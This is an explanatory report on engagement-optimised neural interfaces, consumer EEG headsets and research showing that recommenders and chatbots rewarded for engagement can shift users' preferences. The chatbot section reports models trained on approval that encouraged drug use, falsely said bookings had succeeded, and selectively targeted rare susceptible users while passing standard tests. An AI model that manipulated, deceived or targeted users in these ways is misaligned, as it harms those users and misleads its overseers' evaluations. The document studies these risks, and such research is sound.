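# Engagement-optimised neural interfaces and the manipulation of user choice

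## Neural interfaces, engagement and what it means to change a preference

A neural interface is a device that records signals from the nervous system, stimulates it, or does both. Doctors and researchers have used such devices for decades, for example to detect epilepsy and treat Parkinson's disease. Companies now also sell them to the public, mostly as headbands and headphones marketed for tracking concentration, stress or sleep. The large social media and video services use software to choose what each person sees, and they train that software to hold attention. An engagement-optimised neural interface would combine the two, using signals from a person's nervous system to select or adjust what that person experiences, with the aim of keeping them using it.

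Such a system could hold attention by finding what a person already wants or by changing what they want. Researchers worry about the second possibility. No product on sale in late 2026 is publicly known to rank content by brain signals, so the evidence comes from related cases: theory and simulation, laboratory studies of the brain, patients with implants, social media feeds and persuasive chatbots.

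### Devices that read and devices that write

Reading, in this field, means inferring a mental state from neural signals. Writing means changing neural activity, either by stimulation or by feedback.

Most consumer neural interfaces use electroencephalography (EEG), in which electrodes on or near the scalp pick up the faint voltages produced when very large numbers of neurons fire in step. The skull blurs the signal, so an EEG trace shows broad rhythms but only roughly where they come from. *Modeling User Preferences via Brain-Computer Interfacing* (Leiva, Traver and colleagues, 2024) describes EEG as having low spatial resolution and a low signal-to-noise ratio. The Cockrell School of Engineering at the University of Texas adds that muscle movements, eye blinks and noise from the surroundings disturb the signal. Headphones and earpieces put the electrodes around the ear, which makes them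 easier to wear all day but leaves most of the head uncovered.

In a small study, *Design and validation of a modular smart headband with embroidered electrodes*, Bennett (2026) tested a headband with six fabric electrodes on ten healthy people and compared it with a commercial system that uses wet sponges. The headband detected the change in the alpha rhythm, a slow oscillation that strengthens when people close their eyes, and the brain's response to an odd sound or picture in a run of identical ones. It did both about as well as the commercial system. Detecting whether someone likes a video would be much harder.

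Some headbands instead use functional near-infrared spectroscopy (fNIRS), which shines infrared light through the skull and tracks changes in blood oxygen. These changes lag brain activity by seconds. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) also tracks blood oxygen and gives a much sharper picture, but it needs a large hospital scanner, so it matters here only as a research tool.

Wrist sensors take their readings further from the brain. They pick up the electrical signals that nerves send to the muscles of the hand, and software turns these into commands. *Safeguarding Brain Data* (Genser, Damianos and Yuste, 2024) gives the example of CTRL-Labs, whose wristband lets users open a digital fist by imagining that they open their own. These signals reveal a good deal about what a hand is about to do but very little about the user's mood or tastes.

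Implants sit inside the skull, close to the brain cells, so they record a far finer signal than devices worn outside it. Genser and colleagues cite a paralysed man who used an implant to write 90 characters a minute with up to 94 percent accuracy. Other implants stimulate the brain. Deep brain stimulators, for example, send current through implanted electrodes and help people with Parkinson's disease to move. All of these implants require surgery, and regulators treat them as medical devices. People can also buy a stimulator that needs no surgery. The Flow headset, which its maker sells for depression, passes a weak current between electrodes on the scalp. This stimulation is imprecise because the current spreads through a large area of tissue.

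A system can act on its wearer without a stimulator. A headset that only records brain activity forms a closed loop when it is connected to a screen that changes in response. The system measures the person's response, changes what the screen shows, and measures again.

### How a feed learns to hold attention

A recommender system is software that selects and orders the items a user sees. Engagement is measured use, such as clicks, seconds watched or return visits, and engagement optimisation means choosing or training the system's behaviour to increase it. Ruth, a hypothetical but ordinary user, opens a short-video app after dinner intending to watch for twenty minutes, and usually stops after an hour. She has also been meaning to practise the guitar.

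The app begins by predicting. For every clip it might show, a model trained on past behaviour estimates what Ruth would do, and the software combines the estimates into a score. A simple version looks like this:

score = a × (chance that she finishes the clip) + b × (chance that she shares it) + c × (seconds she is likely to watch)

The company that runs the app sets the weights a, b and c. Suppose it puts all the weight on seconds watched. The model predicts that Ruth will watch 41 seconds of a dog rescue, 28 seconds of a street prank and 25 seconds of a guitar lesson, so the app ranks them in that order. The app then observes that Ruth watches all 60 seconds of the dog rescue and puts the phone down before she reaches the guitar lesson. Finally, the company retrains the model on the new records. The prediction for clips like the dog rescue rises from 41 seconds towards 60, and the next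 day's feed has more animals in it.

Nobody has asked Ruth whether she meant to spend the minute that way. The model has learned nothing about the guitar lesson, because it learns only from what it has already shown her. A company can add survey answers or taps on a "not interested" button to the formula, though these are far scarcer than viewing data. It can also reward the software for a longer-term outcome, such as whether Ruth comes back next week. A longer horizon gives the software more room to gain from a change in Ruth herself, for reasons theorists have worked out formally.

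If Ruth wore EEG headphones, the software could keep a running estimate of her focus. At the observing step, this could reveal that she watched the prank without paying attention, which viewing time alone cannot show. The model could also use the estimate at the prediction step to learn which clips keep her watching when she is tired. Or the company could replace viewing time with the focus estimate in the scoring formula, and the software would then learn to raise the brain signal itself.

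Leiva and colleagues argue for using brain signals in roughly this way. They consider clicks and the time someone spends on an item to be only rough guides to what people care about, because people also look at things that are merely conspicuous or outrageous. Brain responses also require no deliberate action from the user. The accuracy so far is modest. In one experiment, 31 people looked at pictures while fNIRS sensors recorded their brains, and software then predicted how pleasant or unpleasant each picture was. The software was right less than 60 percent of the time using one person's signals, and 65 percent of the time when it pooled signals from five people. Leiva and colleagues point out that weak readings can still be useful to a system built on them. That seems right for a feed, which could collect thousands of readings from a single user.

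Whether Ruth would benefit depends on what the company optimises for. A signal that could separate interest from outrage might help an app show her more of what she values, but if the company optimises only for time spent on the app, the same signal would help keep her there past her twenty minutes. Like a click, a focus estimate is also an imperfect measure of what people value, because they concentrate hard on plenty of things they would rather not have seen.

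### Behaviour, belief, preference and meta-preference

Suppose that after six months Ruth watches for ninety minutes a night instead of sixty. Several quite different changes could lie behind that figure.

Perhaps only her behaviour has changed. The app now starts the next clip by itself, so stopping takes effort that it did not take before. If she switches that feature off, she goes back to an hour.

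Perhaps the clips have changed her beliefs, by persuading her that half an hour of video rests the mind better than half an hour of guitar. She still wants to rest in the evening, and good evidence that the guitar is more restful could send her back to it.

A preference is what a person is disposed to want or choose, as distinct from what they believe and what they do on one occasion. Ruth's preference has changed if she would now choose the clips over the guitar even with autoplay turned off and with accurate beliefs about both.

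A meta-preference is a preference about one's own preferences. Throughout the six months, Ruth may have wished that she wanted the clips less. Many people who call themselves hooked on their phones are in this position. Their preference has changed, but they still wish they wanted their phones less. If Ruth one day stops minding, her meta-preference has changed too, although she spends her evenings exactly as she did the week before. This change is hard to detect from outside because her discontent was the main sign that the app was working against her own aims.

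The app records ninety minutes in every one of these cases. An estimate of focus would not distinguish them either, because it measures attention in the moment. To tell them apart, someone has to change Ruth's setting, correct any mistaken beliefs she has or ask her what she wishes. Even then the cases can be hard to separate, because a habit that lasts for years looks much like a preference and people can be wrong about their own wishes.

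A preference shift is any change in a person's preferences over time, and it need not be harmful. A good guitar teacher deliberately changes a pupil's preferences, and the pupil is usually grateful. Philosophers disagree about which ways of changing preferences count as manipulation.

### What people could buy in late 2026

Neurotechnology companies have moved towards consumer products increasingly quickly since 2018, according to an analysis of 271 firms by the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. Two launches from September and October 2026 are representative of the current products.

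The Neurable One is a pair of $499 wireless headphones with 12 EEG sensors in the ear pads (Leong, *Neurable Launches $499 AI Headphones That Read Brain Waves*, 2026). According to IT之家's *Neurable One头戴式耳机发布* (2026), they give the wearer readings of focus, calmness, cognitive load, cognitive speed and wakefulness, as well as the strength of the EEG in different frequency bands. Neurable processes the data on its own servers, keeps them for up to 18 months and lets users request deletion at any time. Under US rules, the headphones are not a medical device and cannot be used to diagnose or treat anything. Pero (2026), in *Neurable’s Wireless Headphones Track How Close Your Brain Is to Burnout*, describes a further measure called "capacity", which estimates how much longer the wearer can concentrate before burning out. Pero also notes that the new model takes readings whenever the wearer has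 it on, whereas earlier models recorded only during set sessions. Of these features, continuous recording would be the most useful to the operator of a feed.

"Focus" here is the output of a classifier. Neurable says its machine-learning models, trained on EEG from a large number of customers, sort the signal into mental states. The company acknowledges that a pattern indicating focus in one person might look different in another. In *I Let a Brain-Scanning Headset 'Prime' My Focus*, Barr (2026) describes trying a gaming headset that Neurable developed with HP's HyperX brand and raises the more basic problem of how anyone can measure "flow" or know when a person is truly focused.

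Reviews were mixed. Pero warned that hair can obscure the signal and that moment-to-moment readings from home EEG devices may be inconsistent. *Neurable One review* (Cooper, 2026) credited the headphones with helping the reviewer stay focused, but one wearer's impression is not enough to tell whether the sensors helped or the decision to monitor one's concentration did. Engadget's *Neurable's brainwave-tracking Master & Dynamic headphones* repeated the company's claim of "lab-level accuracy" for an earlier model, the MW75 Neuro, which had the same number of EEG channels. BGR's reviewer found that model "heavy, expensive, and not really all that useful", at least for now.

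The Atlas 1.0, which also costs $499, is a small disc that sticks to the skin behind the ear. Campbell (2026), in *The Atlas 1.0 'Brain Wearable' Can Tell if You're Locked In*, reports that it combines EEG with skin conductance, head movement and the pattern of the wearer's speech, though not its content. The app uses these to compute three live figures. "Presence" is meant to show whether attention is directed inward or outward, "Stress" the level of psychological stress, and "Energy Burn" the rate at which the wearer uses mental resources. The app also relies partly on self-reported information, asking users to share their calendars and label periods when the figures changed. The software and fresh adhesive pads cost $30 a month. Campbell wrote that the accuracy of these measurements "remains to be seen". The first batch of pre-orders sold out within days, according to TechRadar's *Atlas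 promises 'a new generation of brain wearable'*.

None of these figures measures liking or wanting. If Ruth wore either device through her evening, it might detect that she was alert and paying attention to something other than her own thoughts, but it would not detect whether she was glad to be.

### What the makers may do with the data

Genser and colleagues wrote *Safeguarding Brain Data* for the Neurorights Foundation, which Yuste chairs and which advocates legal protection for neural data. They searched the internet for neurotechnology that consumers could buy without a doctor or researcher, excluding devices that stimulate without recording, and found 30 companies. Their tables list 27 of the 30 products or product lines as using EEG. Two researchers separately coded each company's privacy policy and user agreements, with a third to settle disagreements. The team compared the results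 with six data protection standards, including the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation.

They concluded that 29 of the 30 companies appeared to have access to their customers' neural data without meaningful limits. Only 13 mentioned neural data in their policies. Another nine had policies that covered the product but not neural data, and eight had policies that covered only website visits. Twenty companies said they could share personal information with third parties in some circumstances, one said it could not, and nine were unclear. Two implied that they sold data, four said they did not, and 24 did not say. Fourteen gave customers an explicit right to have data deleted, so Neurable's deletion terms for its 2026 headphones are better than what most of the companies promised in writing two years earlier.

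Genser and colleagues reviewed documents. They did not test the products or observe what any company did with its data, and they make no claim about the companies' intentions. Some of their totals also count unclear policies as permission. For example, the 29 companies that they say "can and may" transfer data to third parties include nine whose policies were unclear. The review dates from April 2024, and the market has changed since.

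By the review's estimate, a typical device needs only about one ten-thousandth of the data it records to do its job. The surplus can be used later for other purposes. For example, a company could run recordings it made to estimate attention through different software. Genser and colleagues have the diagnosis of brain disease in mind, but the same recordings could in principle train a feed's model to predict what holds a wearer's attention.

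### The nearest things to a brain-ranked feed

A few products already use brain signals to influence what the user gets. MyndPlay, one of the 30 companies, sells headsets that let wearers influence films and games through their brain activity. BrainBit, another of the 30, has promoted its headband for online dating by suggesting that users "swipe based on your instinctive reaction". In 2022 L'Oréal and the EEG company EMOTIV began offering in-store consultations that use a customer's brain responses to identify which perfumes they prefer. The perfume service comes closest to an engagement-optimised interface, since it picks items based on a neural reading. However, it does so in a single consultation, and Genser and colleagues do not describe it learning over repeated visits how to keep the customer coming back.

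Neurable's headphones have offered a true closed loop, though a narrow one. A customer quoted on Neurable's website says the music gets louder as concentration deepens. The Hustle's *Can a pair of headphones help you focus?* describes the opposite on the earlier model, with the volume rising as a nudge when attention slips. In both accounts, the brain signal controls the volume but not which track comes next.

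Two social media companies have bought makers of neural interfaces. Meta, then called Facebook, acquired CTRL-Labs in 2019 for about $1 billion, and Snap acquired the headset maker NextMind in 2022. Both technologies let users give commands, such as pressing a virtual button by concentrating on it, and neither purchase shows that the company intends to rank posts by neural data. But a company could do so without announcing it. Of 30 makers, 17 publish nothing about how they handle neural data, so the absence of a known case is less reassuring than it would be if makers disclosed more.

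## Theory and simulation: why a system rewarded for engagement may change its users

The argument that an engagement-optimised system could change its users does not depend on brain signals. Researchers developed it for ordinary feeds and chatbots and tested it by running these systems on simulated users.

### A model in which users can change

The model divides time into steps, one for each item the system shows. At step t the user is in a state, θₜ, which includes everything that affects their response: their preferences, and also their beliefs and mood. The system shows an item, xₜ, and receives a reward, r(θₜ, xₜ), which might be 1 if the user clicks and 0 if not. The item may also change the user. A transition rule gives the probability of each possible next state:

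P(θₜ₊₁ given θₜ and xₜ)

The system chooses items to make the expected total reward as large as possible:

total = r(θ₁, x₁) + r(θ₂, x₂) + … + r(θₙ, xₙ)

Here n is the horizon, the number of steps over which the system adds up reward. Many versions also multiply later rewards by a discount factor between 0 and 1, so that they count for less. With a factor of 0, only the next response counts.

If users never changed, the best strategy would be to find out what they like and show it to them. But xₜ appears in the transition rule as well as in the reward. Let V(θ) stand for the most reward the system can still expect to collect from a user in state θ. The best item at any step is then the one that maximises

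r(θₜ, xₜ) + expected V(θₜ₊₁)

The problem comes from the V term, which is higher when a user's preferences yield more engagement. If the system can move a user towards such preferences by showing a less engaging item now, doing so can increase total engagement. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, give two reasons why some preferences might yield more engagement than others. More content may be available to satisfy them, or people with strong tastes may engage more than people with mild ones.

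A system rewarded for engagement can change its users by trying different sequences of items, recording the engagement that follows and repeating the sequences that did best. Nobody has to program it to change them, and it does not need an explicit description of their preferences.

### Twenty clips for Ruth

Suppose a video app can show Ruth either varied clips, such as cooking, music and guitar lessons, or sensational ones. The numbers here are invented. The probability that Ruth engages with a varied clip is 0.6, however many she has seen. For the first sensational clip it is 0.4, but each one she sees raises the probability for the next by 0.05, up to a limit of 0.9. The rise reflects a real change in her tastes.

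Over 20 showings, varied clips yield 20 × 0.6 = 12 engagements. Sensational clips yield 6.25 over the first ten showings, as the probability of engagement rises from 0.4 to 0.85, and 9 over the last ten, when it stays at 0.9, for a total of 15.25.

Sensational clips do worse at first, producing 2.5 engagements over the first five showings, against 3 for varied clips. The totals are equal at 5.4 after nine showings, and sensational clips are ahead from the tenth. A system with a horizon of nine clips therefore gains nothing by changing Ruth's tastes, but one with a horizon of 20 gains 3.25 engagements. Mixing the two kinds of clip does not help, because every varied clip shown after Ruth's tastes have changed reduces the gain.

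A designer could subtract a penalty from the system's score for changing Ruth. Her probability of engaging with sensational clips rises from 0.4 to 0.9, a shift of 0.5, so a penalty of 6.5 per unit of shift cancels the gain of 3.25. Above 6.5, varied clips are the better choice again. At 7, the sensational strategy scores 15.25 − 3.5 = 11.75, compared with 12 for varied clips.

This penalty applies whether or not the change is good for Ruth. With "guitar lessons" in place of "sensational clips", the arithmetic would be the same, and the penalty would stop the app from helping her develop a taste she has been hoping to acquire.

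### Drift without planning

A short-sighted, or myopic, system ignores V and compares only the immediate rewards. At the start it compares 0.6 with 0.4 and shows Ruth a varied clip, and it does the same at the next step. Since it never accepts a loss now for a gain later, it has no incentive to cultivate her taste for sensational clips.

It can still cultivate that taste by accident. Feeds routinely try out items whose appeal is uncertain. If Ruth happens to see five sensational clips this way, her probability of engaging with the next one reaches 0.65. The short-sighted system then ranks sensational clips first, and each further showing raises the probability until it reaches 0.9, the same level as with the system that planned ahead.

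*Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (Lankireddy, Nair and Manjunath, 2025) analyses a similar situation mathematically. The recommender is a contextual bandit, a common type of algorithm that updates its estimates after every recommendation. It assumes that users' preferences are fixed, but in the model the recommendations pull those preferences towards whatever the system shows. Under some conditions the algorithm still learns what the population likes. The result depends heavily on how often it tries something new instead of repeating what has worked, and algorithms that repeat more can polarise their users.

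A short planning horizon removes an incentive for the system to change its users, but the system may still change them because its reward includes no penalty for doing so.

### Hidden incentives

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) named the general phenomenon, in which an algorithm changes the distribution of its own inputs. A system that predicts clicks can become more accurate by improving its model of its users or by making them more predictable. It can make them more predictable by changing their interests or by driving away those whose clicks are hard to predict.

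Krueger and colleagues distinguish between an incentive that exists because some behaviour would improve performance and one that a given learning method can discover. A short-sighted learner normally cannot discover the benefits of changing its users, so the incentive to change them stays hidden. They asked whether an apparently harmless change to the training procedure could reveal it.

One of their tests was a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which the learner plays against its own previous move. Defecting always earns half a point more than cooperating on the current move, but it lowers the reward on the next move by a full point. The researchers set the discount factor to 0, so the learner should defect every time, and with ordinary training it did.

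They then added population-based training, which trains many copies of a learner side by side. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth and slightly alters their settings. With this method, the learners often cooperated. Each one still aimed only at its immediate reward, but the copies that happened to cooperate did better over several moves, so the selection process kept them. Cooperation was more common with larger populations and shorter intervals between rounds of selection. Even without such selection, the short-sighted learner kept cooperating 80 to 90 percent of the time in three of five runs of Q-learning, a standard trial-and-error method.

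In a simulated news feed, population-based training made predictions accurate sooner. It also changed users' interests faster and further, and changed the mix of users faster. After a few hundred steps, one type of user usually dominated. The extra change appeared only among learners with more than 60 percent accuracy, which suggests that weak systems may not predict well enough to find the incentive.

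Krueger and colleagues also tried a remedy called context swapping, which moves learners between separate copies of the environment so that none benefits from the changes it has made. This worked in the simple tests but not in the news feed.

As the researchers point out, the simulated users changed because the environment was written that way. But the experiment also showed that the choice of training method affected how much they changed. This is relevant to companies whose feeds optimise only for the next click, because a company that tests several versions of a feed for a month and keeps whichever brings the most people back is still selecting for results over a month.

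### User tampering

*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) examines recommender systems that plan ahead by design. These systems use reinforcement learning, which trains software by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible over time. Facebook and others had begun using it for recommendation by 2021.

In the opening example, two students, Alice and Bob, have each clicked on the same three articles about student politics. Alice is interested in politics, but Bob clicked because his friends were in the photographs. The system has identical records for both, yet an article about national politics will probably interest only Alice. Any realistic model therefore needs a variable for the interests that the system cannot observe.

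Recommendations can then lead to reward in two ways. The system can show an article that suits the user's interests and collect the click, as its designers intend. It can also show an article that changes those interests and collect more clicks later. Kasirzadeh and Evans call the second of these user tampering. They say that a system exploits user tampering if its learned policy differs from the one the same training would have produced if recommendations had no effect on interests. Researchers can apply this definition without judging intent, but it requires a comparison that they can make in a simulation and not with real people.

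In their simulation, a Q-learning recommender showed each user 30 political articles, chosen from a left-wing, a centrist and a right-wing source. A "strong left" user, for instance, began with a 0.4 chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 0.1 chance for each of the other two kinds. When partisan users saw an article from the opposing side, they became more likely to click on articles from their own side. The researchers based this rule on studies in which exposure to opposing views on social media increased polarisation, though they describe their version as greatly simplified.

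The recommender learned a strategy with three phases. It showed left-wing users centrist and left-wing articles for roughly the first quarter of the session, which revealed what kind of user it had. In the second quarter it showed them mostly right-wing articles, although they rarely clicked on them. For the second half it showed them left-wing articles, which they had become more eager to read. It did the reverse with right-wing users. It could not usefully change centrists' interests, and mostly showed them what they already liked. It used the same strategy on partisan users it had not been trained on.

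Kasirzadeh and Evans compared the polarising strategy with a crude alternative, which picked articles at random for the first third of the session and then stuck with the source that had done best. The two earned similar total rewards. This worries Kasirzadeh and Evans, because repeated training runs kept producing the polarising strategy when a mostly harmless one was about as good. But an operator in this simulated world could also have given up the polarising strategy with little loss of reward.

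In these studies the influence was a side effect of seeking engagement. A master's thesis by Sparr (2022), *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems*, extended the idea to recommenders rewarded for shifting political opinion, including one meant to polarise users and one meant to depolarise them. Sparr presents this as a future risk and does not claim that existing systems can do it.

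### Predicting and penalising preference shifts

In 2022, Carroll, Dragan and their colleagues developed a way for designers to check a recommender before releasing it. The method estimates how the new system would change people's preferences, compares those changes with ones the designers consider safe, and penalises the difference.

They tested the method on simulated users, because nobody can check an estimate against a real person's true preferences. They represented both preferences and items as directions on a circle, and users got more out of items that pointed the same way as their preferences. Over time, users' preferences shifted towards ones they expected the feed to satisfy. In two regions of the circle, users also chose less randomly, which let a recommender get more engagement from them. The researchers designed the simulation this way so that a system that planned ahead would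 benefit from shifting users' preferences.

The learned user model was a neural network trained on 7,500 sequences of ten interactions each. Its only inputs were the lists of items on offer and the users' choices. From these it estimated the preferences behind the next choice, using an assumed formula linking preferences to choices. To forecast the effect of a new recommender, the researchers had the network simulate a choice, added that choice to the user's history and repeated the process. The network's estimates were nearly as good as those from an exact calculation that used the true rules of the simulation.

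The researchers measured departures from two "safe shifts", which are changes that designers are prepared to trust, so that they didn't have to define a harmful change. In the first, users keep their initial preferences. In the second, their preferences develop as they would with a feed that picks items at random, which the researchers call "natural" preference shifts. For each item a user chose, the researchers calculated how much the user would have valued it under each baseline. The penalised systems had to do well on both measures and on engagement, with all three weighted equally.

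The results below come from training and testing with the true rules of the simulation. Higher numbers are better.

| Recommender | Engagement | Value by initial preferences | Value by "natural" preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Planning, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Short-sighted, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Planning, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

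Without a penalty, the planning system got the most engagement, but from items that its users would initially have found worthless. The short-sighted system pushed users in the same direction, though less far. The penalty largely corrected the planning system, but it also cut that system's engagement by about 30 percent, to below that of the unpenalised short-sighted system. Carroll and colleagues describe this loss as slight, but a company that earns money from viewing time might well object to it.

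The penalty also worked when the researchers trained the planning system on the learned user model instead of the true rules. The penalised system scored 15.52 on the three measures combined, compared with 3.36 for an unpenalised system trained the same way. Scores estimated with the learned model ranked the systems correctly, but the estimate for the unpenalised system was 7.17, more than twice its true score. A company that relied on such a model to decide whether a feed was safe enough could therefore be badly misled about a harmful one.

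The choice of baseline is also open to dispute. Someone without the app does not watch randomly chosen clips, and people may not want to keep their initial preferences. The 2026 paper *Constructive Alignment* also measures change against a baseline, but does so to set a limit on influence, which it calls "bounded influence".

### Which preferences should count

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) addressed the problem of baselines in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. In their model, each state of the user has its own reward function, so the same event can be good by a person's old preferences and bad by their new ones.

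Their main example is Bob, whose AI system can expose him to conspiracy theories. Bob does not want this and rates the first exposure at −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who rates every further exposure at +100. No policy is best by both standards, because the original Bob would want the system never to show him such material, even if he came to like it, and the new Bob would want the system always to show it.

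Recommenders trained by reinforcement learning count each click when it happens, so by default they score each step by the preferences the person has at that moment. By that measure, turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist is the better strategy over any horizon longer than two steps.

The paper proves a more general result for cases with two possible sets of preferences and no way back from the second to the first. If the best average reward per step is higher after the change than without it, and the horizon is long enough, every optimal policy changes the user. This is because the reward lost in bringing about the change is fixed, while the gain grows with every further step. Ruth's example works in much the same way. The system loses a little engagement over the first few clips while converting her, and eventually gets 0.9 per clip instead of 0.6.

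A shorter horizon is only a partial solution. It rules out influence that takes many steps and weakens the incentive for influence whose reward is delayed. But it can also encourage influence whose drawbacks appear later. Clickbait gets a click now and makes people trust the feed less afterwards, so a system that looks only one step ahead will use it, though one with a longer horizon may not. According to the paper, avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons.

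The paper compares eight objectives that a designer might choose and finds problems with all of them. If the system judges everything by the person's final preferences, it is free to change them. In Ruth's case, it would count it as a success if she stopped minding her ninety minutes a night. If the system uses her initial preferences instead, it may hold her to them after she has good reason to change them. It may also change her anyway. In another example from the paper, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, and an assistant that helps him achieve it turns him into a poet who hates the life.

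The most cautious objective allows the system to influence a person only if every version of that person it could bring about would consider the outcome at least as good as having no system. In several of the examples, including Bob's, the only policy that meets this condition is to do nothing. Carroll and colleagues conclude that the question of what is optimal for someone whose preferences change may have no definitive answer. They are still cautiously optimistic, because people help one another acceptably without having solved this problem.

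### Chatbots trained on approval

A language model has many more ways to influence a user than a feed does, because it writes its own content instead of choosing among existing items. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained language models to win approval from simulated users. They mainly used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already been through safety training. In each round, the model talked to the simulated users, received a thumbs up or thumbs down, and was trained further on the results.

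Users had four kinds of conversation with the model. They told a therapy-style chatbot about a harmful urge, asked for help with a booking that was going to fail, asked for advice about doing something risky for the first time, or asked political questions. Within a few rounds of training, the model was encouraging drug use, falsely reporting that bookings had succeeded, leaving out the dangers of risky actions and agreeing with extreme political views.

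The researchers then made only 2 percent of the users in the therapy conversations susceptible, meaning that those users would reward the chatbot for encouraging harmful behaviour. The model learned to recognise them from cues in their background descriptions, such as signs of gullibility or dependence. It encouraged their harmful behaviour and continued to treat the other users appropriately. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language found no difference between this model and the original.

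Attempts to prevent the behaviour had mixed results. Safety examples did little, even when they made up as much as three quarters of the training data. Using another language model to remove harmful conversations from the data helped in some settings. In the booking task, this stopped the lying, but the chatbot learned instead to talk users out of booking, which is harder to detect.

The study used only simulated users, and the researchers decided in advance that some would reward harmful answers. It found that a chatbot will learn during training to target such users if they exist, even when they are rare. It provides less evidence about lasting changes in preference, because the susceptible users in the therapy conversations already wanted to do what the chatbot encouraged, and the conversations were only one or two turns long. Experiments with horizons of up to ten steps produced little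 additional harm, which Williams and colleagues attribute to unstable training. They expect better methods to make longer-term manipulation more effective.

Later work suggests that the harm varies from model to model. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small models to write social media posts that a simulated audience would prefer. Both models' posts became more popular with that audience. For Qwen3-8B, the share of posts containing disinformation rose from 1.7 to 4.8 percent, which the abstract reports as a 188.6 percent increase. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the share fell from 7.8 to 5.5 percent, a decrease the abstract does not mention.

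El and Zou also provide some evidence that what a model learns from simulated audiences carries over to people. In 925 comparisons, participants preferred a trained model's product descriptions to the original model's 56 percent of the time. But they were choosing between two texts, and the study did not measure whether reading either changed what they wanted.

### How much depends on the assumptions

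The logic of the argument is sound. If content can move people towards preferences that yield more engagement, a system that optimises engagement over a long enough horizon will increase its reward by moving them. Simulations show that standard training methods can find such strategies without anyone intending it. Neither the argument nor the simulations can establish that real people change in the way the argument requires.

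Small changes to the assumptions can reverse the result. If each sensational clip raises Ruth's probability of engaging by 0.02 instead of 0.05, 20 showings of sensational clips yield 11.8 engagements, fewer than the 12 from varied clips, and the incentive to change her disappears. It also disappears if she gets bored with sensational clips. No one has measured these rates for real feeds well enough to tell whether the incentive exists, and the rates presumably differ between people and kinds of content.

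Users in most of these models are also passive. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025), a theoretical study, instead models people who sometimes ignore recommendations to protect their original opinions. This can limit the drift, and under some conditions it leaves them better off even though they consume less. Ruth could do the same by skipping every prank video, if she noticed what was happening.

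Learning the transition rule from records of real behaviour avoids having to invent it, but the same behaviour can have several explanations. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) describes one that doesn't involve changing tastes. If a feed underestimates someone's interest in a topic, it rarely shows that topic and so collects little evidence that could correct the mistake. A temporary promotion can supply that evidence, after which the feed keeps showing more of the topic and the person keeps watching it. This looks like a preference shift in the records, but only the system's estimate has changed.

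The other weak point is how far ahead the systems plan. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues wrote in 2022 that recommenders had traditionally been short-sighted and that optimising for long-term engagement was a growing trend. Research on long-term optimisation has continued, for instance in *Reinforce Lifelong Interaction Value of User-Author Pairs for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (2025), but there is little public evidence about how far ahead the largest feeds now plan. If a feed predicts only the next few responses, accidental drift and selection between versions are more plausible causes of preference change than the deliberate-looking strategies found with Q-learning.

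### What a brain signal would change

None of these studies used a neural signal as the reward, so the effects of doing so have to be inferred from the model. The most obvious difference is the amount of feedback, since a click gives one yes or no per clip, whereas a headset could estimate focus every second.

More feedback would let the system learn faster. If Ruth's true probability of engaging with varied clips is 0.6, an estimate based on 20 clips has a standard error of about 0.11, which is large compared with the differences the app is trying to detect. Ten independent readings per clip would reduce it to about 0.035. The real improvement would be smaller, because readings taken a few seconds apart tend to be similar and the headset makes errors.

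The system could also use the readings to infer more about the user's current state. The recommender that Kasirzadeh and Evans trained needed about a quarter of each session to identify the type of user, and a system with continuous readings might need less. The chatbots that targeted susceptible people identified them from clues in text. A system could use signs of tiredness or wandering attention in the same way, and might also detect when a person is most susceptible.

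Richer feedback does not always lead to more influence, though. El and Zou compared training on the audience's choices alone with training that also used the audience's written reasons. In the social media task, adding the reasons made Qwen's posts more popular and increased their disinformation, but it made Llama's posts slightly less popular and reduced their disinformation. Written reasons are very different from an EEG trace, but they are the closest comparison available.

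Faster readings could shorten how far ahead a system plans. With a discount factor of 0.99, a reward loses half its weight after about 69 steps. That is over an hour if each step is a one-minute clip, but little more than a minute if the system makes a new decision every second, which is far too short to cultivate anyone's tastes. Designers could avoid this by keeping to one decision per clip while still taking readings every second, or by raising the discount factor. Faster readings could also let a company compare versions of its software more often, and in experiments by Krueger and colleagues, more frequent selection made short-sighted learners more likely to act on long-term incentives.

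A device that only reads brain activity would not make Ruth's preferences easier to change. However precisely the app measured her responses, it would still have to show her ten sensational clips before it gained from changing her tastes. Rewarding it for focus instead of clicks would not remove the incentive to change them, because the app would still gain by moving her towards whatever tastes kept her focused.

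With better readings, a designer who wanted to penalise such changes might detect earlier that Ruth's responses were shifting. But the penalty also depends on how her preferences would have developed without the app, which no sensor can record.

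## Experiments on reading: what brain signals reveal about choices

A brain signal is useful to a feed only if it contains information about what people want that their clicks and ratings do not. Some researchers have looked for this information by testing whether brain scans of a small group predict what thousands of strangers choose. Others have recorded brain activity from one person at a time and tried to infer what that person likes.

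### Forecasting what strangers will watch

Neuroforecasting uses brain activity from a few dozen people to forecast the behaviour of a much larger population. In *Brain activity forecasts video engagement in an internet attention market*, Tong, Acikalin and colleagues (2020) scanned 40 people with fMRI and excluded four from the analysis because they moved too much. Participants first looked at 64 thumbnails from two popular science channels on YouTube and said which videos they would like to watch. They then watched 32 of the videos, which lasted between 54 and 172 seconds. They could skip the rest of each video after the first few seconds, and on average they skipped 74 percent of the videos.

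The researchers focused on four brain regions, including the nucleus accumbens, a small region deep in the brain that becomes more active when people anticipate a reward, and the anterior insula, which they associate with anxiety and other kinds of arousal. They averaged the whole group's activity over the first four seconds of each video, then compared it with the video's views per day since it went on YouTube and how much of it the average YouTube viewer watched.

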